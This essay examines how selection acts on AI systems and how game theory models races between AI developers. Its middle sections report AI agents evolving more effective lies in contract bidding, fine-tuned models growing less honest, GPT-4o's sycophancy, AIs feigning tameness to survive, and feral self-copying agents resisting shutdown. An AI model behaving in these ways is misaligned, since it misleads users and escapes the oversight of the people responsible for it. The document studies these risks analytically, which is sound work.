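Selection acts on AI at several levels, starting inside the training process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. A model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated kinds of response more likely. Selection here acts on ways of responding, so a habit that earns good ratings becomes more common whether or not anyone wanted it.

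Developers then choose among whole models. OpenAI tests many small changes separately and combines them into a candidate. The candidate goes through automated tests, trials by expert staff and an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares the results. Models that do badly aren't released to the public, and later models build on those that do well.

Customers select among AI systems by subscribing, cancelling and switching. Their money affects which firms can afford more chips and researchers, so a growing share of new models use a successful firm's methods. A failed firm's methods disappear unless someone else has adopted them.

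An AI agent that could copy itself onto other computers could spread without help from developers or customers. Computer viruses already spread this way, but most make identical copies, so selection has no variation to act on. An AI agent might rewrite its own instructions as it spread, which would create that variation.

A "generation" means something different at each level. The times below are rough guesses, except for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported five major updates to it in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks.

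| Level | What varies | What counts as success | A plausible generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ways of responding | High ratings | One update to the model: seconds or minutes |
| Development | Candidate models | Good test results | One release: weeks or months |
| Customers | Products | Use and payment | One subscription period: about a month |
| Firms | Methods and business practices | Revenue and investment | One investment cycle: a year or more |
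| Self-copying agents | Altered copies | More copies running | One round of copying: minutes or days |

A trait can succeed at one level of selection and fail at another. For example, flattery may earn a model high ratings in training but later embarrass the company so badly that it withdraws the model.

### How quickly a small advantage spreads

Suppose a population contains two variants of a system. The new one starts with a 1 percent share, and in each generation it leaves 10 percent more successors than the old one. The ratio of new to old starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation, so after *n* generations it is 1.1<sup>*n*</sup>/99. The new variant reaches half the population when 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> = 99, which gives *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. It needs another 48 to reach 99 percent.

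For a long time the new variant hardly seems to spread. After ten generations it still makes up less than 3 percent of the population, and someone who checked only then might conclude that it didn't matter.

How long 48 generations last depends on the level at which selection acts. If agents copied themselves every hour, the new variant would make up half the population in two days. With a new release every ten weeks it would take a little over nine years, and with yearly investment cycles it would take 48 years. The number of generations also depends on the size of the advantage, from about 460 for a 1 percent advantage to about 11 for a 50 percent advantage. If AGI arrives within a decade or two, a 10 percent advantage could therefore be decisive among self-copying agents but almost irrelevant among firms.

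The calculation leaves out luck. If a variant begins as a single copy, and the number of successors each copy leaves varies randomly around an average of 1.1 (a Poisson distribution), its line dies out about 82 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the advantage stays constant and that the old variant never acquires the new one's useful feature, though software companies constantly borrow features. Most importantly, it leaves out developers, who can delete a variant they dislike and reduce its share to zero in one generation, however large its advantage.

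### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour "selfish" if it spreads the AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. He argues that competition will weaken AI safety measures, and that selection will then favour selfish systems.

His account starts with ordinary delegation. A company might have an AI produce advertisements from detailed instructions, with a person checking the results. After a year without serious mistakes, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them and asks for a new campaign without giving detailed instructions. Later it may give the AI a budget, control over other AIs, and the power to hire and fire staff. Companies that keep people involved then lose out to those that don't, as in Barnett and colleagues' case for full automation.

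The agents that companies delegate to will differ in how strictly they follow rules. Some companies will tell their agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones will in effect tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent can do everything the first can, and can also take profitable illegal opportunities. Hendrycks infers that it will generally perform better and that companies will copy it.

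He applies similar reasoning to agents that are hard to remove. A company will get rid of an AI that is easy to switch off before one so involved in its daily work that removing it would be disruptive. An AI can also spread by seeming more useful than it is. Human raters reward answers they believe, whether or not those answers are true, so training can favour a system that tells people what they expect to hear.

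Eventually AIs will do much of the work of producing other AIs. Generations that now take months could then take minutes, and the original designers' intentions would soon have little influence. One careful developer couldn't prevent this, because less scrupulous agents built by others would outcompete its own. Hendrycks thinks designers' influence has been eroding for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The field gave up that transparency for today's much more capable systems, which learn for themselves and which even their makers don't fully understand.

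The argument about delegation is persuasive, since checking an AI's work costs money and the savings appear before the accidents. The claim about lawbreaking is weaker. An agent willing to break the law has more options, but it does better only if it can tell which crimes will go undetected. Companies don't usually look for unscrupulous accountants, and many would likewise pay extra for an agent they could trust to stay within the law, because they would bear the fines and lawsuits if it guessed wrong.

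Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also too broad. Under it, an AI that takes over a worker's job often counts as selfish, even if it does exactly what its owner asks. By that standard, selfish AI is almost certain to spread. But the spread of obedient systems that replace workers would not be evidence that later systems will resist being switched off.

### Domestication as an alternative

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they don't think much follows from this, because dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient, largely because people kill dogs that attack humans or stop those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. He starts with a definition broad enough to include breeding, but his conclusions about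 selfishness follow only from blind selection, where nobody with foresight decides which variants continue.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that a process can be more or less Darwinian, and AI development is some way from the typical case. Engineers often introduce changes on purpose, sometimes in large leaps, whereas evolution mostly proceeds by small accidental ones. Companies also take ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix. Most importantly, people choose which systems to keep. Biologists consider an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that test AI models are domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing against other models in the wild. Although developers now use AI for much of their coding, people still decide which models to train and release.

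Competition need not change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich think the history of nuclear power is similar. It became one of the safest sources of energy, although critics had expected competition between suppliers to lower safety standards.

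They admit that AI will be harder to regulate than a reactor. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways to list. Its inner workings are also hard to understand. But breeders, although they produced some poisonous potato varieties, directed selection for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

The poisonous potatoes also support the opposing view, because the breeders had not chosen the poison. Selection by people can easily produce traits they didn't want, such as the breathing problems of flat-faced dogs. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, and that an army could breed extremely dangerous AI. The comparison with aviation is also too favourable to AI developers, because plane crashes are widely reported, while a customer may never find out that a chatbot's confident answer was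 false.

Deception is a harder problem for the domestication view. An AI that understood how people were selecting it might act tame to survive. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. In a truly Darwinian version of the scenario, selfishness would have to increase a little in each generation without the designers ever responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich have seen no good reason to expect that. This answers Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, since a selfish motive could arise in some other way and their paper explicitly leaves out instrumental convergence.

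They also agree with Hendrycks that if AIs went "feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power, blind selection could well produce systems that seek dominance and refuse to be switched off. They suspect, however, that even then superintelligent systems would plan their own successors rather than leave the matter to evolution.

### The cost of exploring designs

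A 2026 argument against the Darwinian picture is that the cost of training will keep developers to a tiny part of the space of possible designs. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and each builds on its own earlier work. Smaller developers often imitate the leaders or train their models on the leaders' output. On this view, ruthless agents would probably win a fight for survival among a large number of equally intelligent agents picked at random from all possible designs, but nobody is running that contest. The first superintelligence will probably be a recognizable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT, with goals that come from its training, whether its developers intended them or not.

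Selection can only pick from variants that exist, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will end up with whatever goal is fittest in theory. But those variants aren't necessarily safe. If the few leading models all share a flaw, competition between them won't remove it, and even under this argument the first superintelligence might be fatally misaligned.

Creating a new variant of an AI system also costs less than training a frontier model, because anyone can give an existing model new instructions, a memory and a set of tools, which changes its behaviour without any training. The argument that harsh competition is unlikely in 2026 includes the risk that agents with virus-like instructions, loose on the internet or with money of their own, could still bring it about.

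### What would decide between the two accounts

The disagreement depends on facts that people can check, at least in principle, most importantly who controls copying. Boudry and Friederich's comparison fits well if a person must approve every new model and every running copy, but Hendrycks's fits better if agents can pay for their own servers and start new copies.

People also have to notice a trait before they can select against it. Breeders can remove aggression because a bite is obvious, but developers can't select against a false statement that fools every tester. Even a visible trait may survive if the people choosing don't suffer from it. For example, a seller whose AI exaggerates keeps the extra revenue, while the buyers suffer most of the harm.

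The speed of selection also matters, because a correction that takes a month is quick if new systems are released yearly but far too slow if systems are copied hourly. Most current evidence is about whether selection produces traits that nobody asked for, and comes from small experiments and a few episodes at OpenAI.

### Populations of competing agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest experiment so far. Populations of twenty AI agents answered arithmetic problems for imaginary money. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their short written instructions. When an agent ran out of money, a new one replaced it. The model wrote the new agent's instructions by revising those of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rule or how well they had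 done, so they could not plan around the rule.

Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. Under one rule, it lost 500 units for each wrong answer, so it had to be right more than 80 percent of the time to come out ahead. Under the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but it lost one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote, so it had to average fewer than 100 tokens per answer. In the first round, the average agent lost a little over 200 units under either rule. At that rate, it would have run out in about five rounds.

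After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37 percent to 94 percent in the populations penalized for mistakes. In those penalized for using tokens, output had fallen from 309 tokens to 160 and accuracy from 37 percent to 10 percent, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Claude gets long sums right more often when it writes out the steps, so instructions that made it brief also made it less accurate.

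Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy in these populations rose from 38 to 67 percent. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that some of the improvement under the first rule may have come from the rewriting, which tended to produce longer and more careful instructions. The collapse under the second rule happened despite that tendency, so selection probably caused it.

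The change was fast. In eight of the ten runs where agents paid for tokens, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder, and the leading founder's descendants made up 93 percent of the final population on average. Under the earlier formula, a lineage would need an advantage of about 25 percent a round to grow from one agent in twenty to that share, although luck always helps whichever lineage wins.

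The experiment shows that selection can ruin a trait it doesn't reward, even when the agents aren't scheming. It also shows that behaviour can change a lot while the underlying model stays the same, which weakens the argument from the cost of training. It doesn't show that markets will make AI selfish, since only accuracy and length changed. Real customers who wanted correct sums would also soon leave a service that got nine out of ten wrong, so the result is more worrying for work that customers can't easily check.

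In other experiments, agents have become more cooperative over successive generations. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a giving game, and the more successful half of each generation survived to advise the next. Cooperation rose among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those that used GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5. The outcome apparently depends a good deal on the starting model, and therefore on its developer's earlier choices.

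The form of competition also affects how agents behave. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which attacks made up 9 to 14 percent of agents' actions when they had to compete to survive. The attacks stopped completely when every agent survived but only some could reproduce. The agents had no instructions about how to behave, so the difference reflects how the language model responded to each situation. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how different rules affect the same agents than about evolution.

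*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has a more alarming title than its design supports. In the experiment, AI agents competed for contracts in 50 imaginary business situations. Each agent knew its own abilities, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders claimed. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When the researchers allowed deception, the Qwen model's win rate rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after the rewrite, and it also made more false claims.

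But the agents were already dishonest. In single-round bidding, the six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions when their instructions didn't mention deception. Each agent also revised itself only once, and there was no population in which some strategies died out and others multiplied. Ying and colleagues call deception evolutionarily stable, but that normally means a strategy can resist rare challengers over many generations, which a single revision can't establish. They do show that an agent looking for ways to win may settle on more effective lies.

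### Models tuned to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied selection within training by tuning two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product. A version of GPT-4o played twenty customers with different biographies, who picked the pitch they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou used about a thousand products for training and another thousand for testing, and did the same with political candidates and news stories.

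The trained models became somewhat more popular and, in most cases, less honest. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not list a material. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the source gave it as at least 78. The rates below come from the version in which the models also learned from comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for each problem.

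| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

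Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou emphasize relative changes, such as a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts, but that increase means only about 3 more posts in every 100 contained something false. Llama's posts became more accurate. When the researchers repeated the work with simulated people described by age, income and education, false sales claims and populism rose again. On average, though, disinformation in campaign messages didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

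Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, though people who had bought a product and found it wasn't silicone might have chosen differently the next time. El and Zou compared their models with untrained ones. It would also have been useful to compare them with models trained on randomly picked pitches, since some of the change may come simply from training a model on its own writing.

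They also ran into a restriction that fits Boudry and Friederich's account. When they tried to tune one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable block on tuning for sales or social media.

### The rise and fall of GPT-4o

Similar pressures affected OpenAI's GPT-4o, a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

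The update then passed the next stage of selection. It did well in automated tests, though none specifically tracked sycophancy for launch decisions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had paid too much attention to "short-term feedback" and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

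OpenAI saw that something was wrong by Sunday the 27th, changed the model's instructions that night, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to hold back a model that behaves badly, even when its A/B results look good.

Hendrycks and his critics can both cite this case. Selection favoured sycophancy at two levels in a row, even though OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged it. But the company noticed within days and reversed the change, which no one can do for a wild population. Flattery is unusually easy to notice, however. If the update had instead made the model slightly worse at admitting uncertainty, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

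In August 2025 customers forced a different reversal. OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within three days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring the model back, and by the following Wednesday SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that it had returned. The users wanted a version that OpenAI had considered more balanced, not the April update it had withdrawn months earlier.

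GPT-4o had no drive to survive, but it was given a reprieve because enough people were attached to it. Some of its character also passed to its successors. OpenAI (2026) said the feedback had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone. This is inheritance in the loose sense that Lewontin's conditions allow, because the company deliberately recreated a trait that customers had missed.

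The reprieve lasted about six months. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put that at about 100,000 people, though the true number may well have been higher, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had already reported 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. GPT-4o's remaining users protested again, but this time the company did not give in. OpenAI did control which models continued, and it could use that control more easily once most customers had moved on.

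Some of the remaining users tried to make their own replacements. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they used the original GPT-4o, which was still available to software developers, to train versions they could keep on their own computers. These versions were few and depended on people who wanted them, but OpenAI had not chosen to make them and could not easily recall them.

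## Why rivals race even when all would prefer not to

How harshly selection acts on AI systems depends partly on how hard their developers compete, and some company leaders say they would rather compete less. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every other competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) infer that each firm would like to slow down only if its rivals do the same, and ask why that is so hard to arrange.

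Racing means that a developer speeds up its work mainly to reach artificial general intelligence before a rival. Whether racing benefits the developer depends on what the rival does, so this is a problem for game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

The most familiar account treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong essay, disputes this account but sums up its appeal: if we don't build AGI, someone worse will, so we can't stop even though we would like to.

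In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also reject the account, but they first assign numbers to its payoffs. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to refrain from racing, A can expect 3 by refraining too and 4 by racing, so it races. If A expects B to race, it can expect 0 by refraining and 2 by racing, so it still races. B reasons in the same way, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. This happens even if neither makes a mistake or dislikes the other. Promising to refrain doesn't help by itself, because each can still get 4 by breaking its promise if the other keeps it.

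The payoffs of 4 and 0 come from the belief that whoever controls AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. People who want the United States to race usually fear that China would use such an advantage to entrench authoritarian rule. They can add that AGI might cure diseases and greatly increase economic growth, and that delay would postpone these benefits. Slowing down might not make AI much safer, since researchers may need powerful systems to learn how to control them. And if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a huge one. Someone who accepts all this, and expects the other side to race anyway, has a serious argument for racing.

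### How the payoffs might change

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing endangers the racer too. They list five possible catastrophes: AI that escapes human control, deliberate misuse, a preventive war by a rival afraid of losing, a series of disruptions that societies can't absorb, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that individually do as people ask. Making AI follow its developers' intentions would directly prevent only the first. Preventing the others also requires laws, negotiations and time for societies to adjust. Racing hurts technical safety research too, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with systems at each level before stronger ones replace them. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would also encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China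 to cooperate on safety research.

For these reasons Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. By itself this doesn't change anyone's best choice, because 1 is still better than the 0 a developer gets if it refrains while its rival races.

They also doubt that the winner would dominate. A developer might need to be many steps ahead, and a rival falling behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that ran it. AI that improved itself very quickly might open up a large enough lead, but it would also be harder to control, and a state that lost control of its AI would not dominate its rivals. They therefore cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 and say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is still weakly dominant, however, because racing yields the same as refraining against a rival that refrains (3) and more against a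 rival that races (1 rather than 0), so a cautious player would still race.

Their last adjustment changes the game most. It raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that rivals who cooperated could reduce the dangers together.

| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is also the weakest step in the argument. It is reasonable if restraint comes with shared safety research, but two rivals might both hold back out of fear and share nothing. The conclusion can still hold without this step. If the risks of racing alone reduce its value to 2.5, a developer whose rival refrains should refrain too, even if mutual restraint is still worth only 3.

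Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already reached a similar view by starting from the premises of people who favour racing. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race makes war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely.

### Distrust in a stag hunt

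Game theorists call the altered game a stag hunt, or a trust dilemma. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so each hunter stays if he expects the other to stay. If he expects the other to leave, he does better to go after a hare.

Mutual restraint is now stable, since a developer that races against a restrained rival gets 3 instead of 5. But mutual racing is also stable, since a developer that refrains alone gets 0 instead of 1. If A thinks B will refrain with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 5*p* from refraining and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, from racing. Refraining is therefore better only if *p* is above 1/3. In the version where racing alone gives 2.5 and mutual restraint gives 3, *p* has to be above 2/3.

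A race can start even if neither side wants one. Suppose one rival, A, would gladly refrain from racing and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other, B, will too. Then B does something ambiguous, such as ordering a large number of chips, and A's estimate falls to 30 percent. Racing now looks slightly better to A than refraining (an expected payoff of 1.6 against 1.5), and once A races, B has good reason to race as well. Each can then cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to worry.

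Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing can be self-fulfilling. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think that no rival is certain to race and that restraint makes a rival less likely to do so. This seems right, but a government has to decide whether to race before it knows how much its own restraint will influence its rival.

Distrust matters even more in the model in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms would each prefer to stop if the other did, but each suspects that the other may be the type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that if trust is low enough, the firms race until disaster, which is certain to come eventually. With middling trust, they might stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

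### Repeated races and hidden cheating

Developers decide whether to race each time they build a new model, so they can punish a rival for having raced before, which they couldn't do if they chose only once. This can sustain restraint even in the original prisoner's dilemma. We can work out when by treating its payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 as real quantities, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum meant only their order to matter.

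Suppose two developers agree not to race, and each will race forever once it detects a breach. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a developer gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ<sup>2</sup> + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 4 now and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + 2δ, or δ ≥ 0.5, which means the developer values the next round's payoff at least half as much as this round's.

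If cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds, the cheater gets 4 in each round until the punishment starts. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ<sup>*k*</sup>) + 2δ<sup>*k*</sup>, which simplifies to δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 1/2, or δ ≥ 2<sup>−1/*k*</sup>. The discount factor must then be at least 0.71 if cheating stays hidden for two rounds, 0.84 for four and 0.94 for twelve. In each case, a payoff at the time of discovery must matter at least half as much as a payoff today. A company that is short of money, or a government facing an election, may not look that far ahead.

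The prospect of a decisive win further reduces the weight developers give to future payoffs, because the contest may end before those payoffs arrive. Suppose a developer's ordinary impatience gives it a discount factor of 0.95, which is easily high enough to sustain restraint even if cheating goes undetected for four rounds. If there is also a 15 percent chance in each round that an outsider ends the contest with a decisive breakthrough, the effective discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, which is too low to sustain restraint.

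Cooperation is harder to sustain if cheating can itself win the race. Suppose a cheater has a probability *w* of winning before anyone notices, and then keeps getting 4 a round because its rival can no longer retaliate. The condition becomes δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 1/(2(1 − *w*)). With four hidden rounds and a 25 percent chance of winning, δ must be at least 0.90. If the chance is 50 percent or more, the condition cannot be met, however patient the rivals are.

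A known end date also makes cooperation harder. If both developers knew which round would be the last, they would race in it, since neither could punish the other afterwards. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so cooperation need not break down completely, but a confident shared forecast would make it harder to sustain.

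All of this assumes that a hurried win is worth having, but it may not be in the race that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above it. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by permanently keeping to the threshold as it rises. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can last in between. In one example from the middle range, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races straight away, and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up. The leader therefore races for a gain of less than 2 percent, even though both firms would do better by pacing together.

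In this middle range, the threat of permanent racing can keep both firms pacing. But if each firm can hide its new models before release, the threat works only when the time they stay hidden is below some maximum. When the danger is high enough, the firms can keep pacing however long models stay hidden, because racing ahead would be too risky for the firm that did it. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when developers think the danger is serious but not overwhelming.

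In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can therefore destroy an agreement to stop immediately, though very fast detection restores it.

### Trading safety for speed

Developers can also cut a few corners without abandoning safety altogether. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, give the best-known model of this choice. It works like this:

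1. Chance gives each of *n* teams a capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI.
4. With probability *s* that AI is a success. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that skill matters more compared with risk-taking.

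Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win raises its expected payoff by *se*, because the AI succeeds with probability *s* either way and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. The expected loss is ε/*n*, the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the chance that this team wins. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and loss are equal, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or stay at complete safety if that number is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

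If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams compensate by taking fewer precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the level of safety depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting safety pays more whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader keeps its safety level no higher than that, and in a very close race it takes almost no precautions.

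The chances of disaster below follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2, so the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
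| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

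In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance is always safest, which seems to contradict the finding that openness helps rivals pace themselves. But the teams in the model learn how strong their rivals are and then choose once, with no chance to respond to one another. In a repeated race, a developer also learns what its rivals are doing. It has reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, and reason to hold back if it learns that the rival has kept an agreement. A developer that admits inspectors may reveal both its progress and its compliance.

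No team in this model thinks a disaster is worse than losing to a rival it hates, so the teams are more reckless than people who expect an AI disaster to kill everyone, including themselves.

### When disaster is worse than losing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which catastrophe can be worse than defeat. Each of two states chooses either to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, which brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. Winning safely has a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe has a payoff of −*C*, where *C* can be much greater than 1.

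Roussel and colleagues' formulas show how two equally capable states would behave if the winner gets everything and racing gives a large advantage over a rival that pauses. Each state races whatever the other does if *C* is below about 1.6, and pauses whatever the other does if *C* is above about 8.9. Between those values they are in a stag hunt, where each pauses only if it expects the other to. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 percent of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Restraint therefore becomes easier when losing is less frightening, even if AI is just as dangerous.

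A leading state that fears catastrophe may be willing to pause, but a state that is behind may see the pause as its only chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion.

The preprint shows that self-interest can favour a moratorium, but it understates what rivals would lose by pausing. In the model, one side still wins after both have paused, but does so safely, so neither gives up the benefits of superintelligence. A long halt would postpone those benefits, perhaps for decades. The 15 percent estimate of the danger is a judgment based on surveys of researchers, and governments act on their own estimates, which may differ widely.

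Other recent models also include costs and risks that build up before anyone reaches AGI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organization RAND, allows for earnings along the way and for different beliefs about costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, adds shared risks that accumulate and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

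*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. If they race, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on the share of computing power that goes to capability research would stretch this period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these results are illustrations, not predictions.

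The companies in Gan's model go too fast for two reasons. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize, and a catastrophe would destroy all three companies' stakes while each considers only its own. Removing the contest for the prize would eliminate more than 90 percent of the difference in risk between racing and coordinating, though the contest's share looks smaller if the other cause is removed first. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partway.

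### How people play the race

In some later models, the race is a series of rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019) and a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer in each round either spends resources to follow safety rules or ignores them and moves faster. The chance of disaster grows with the number of times the winner has ignored the rules.

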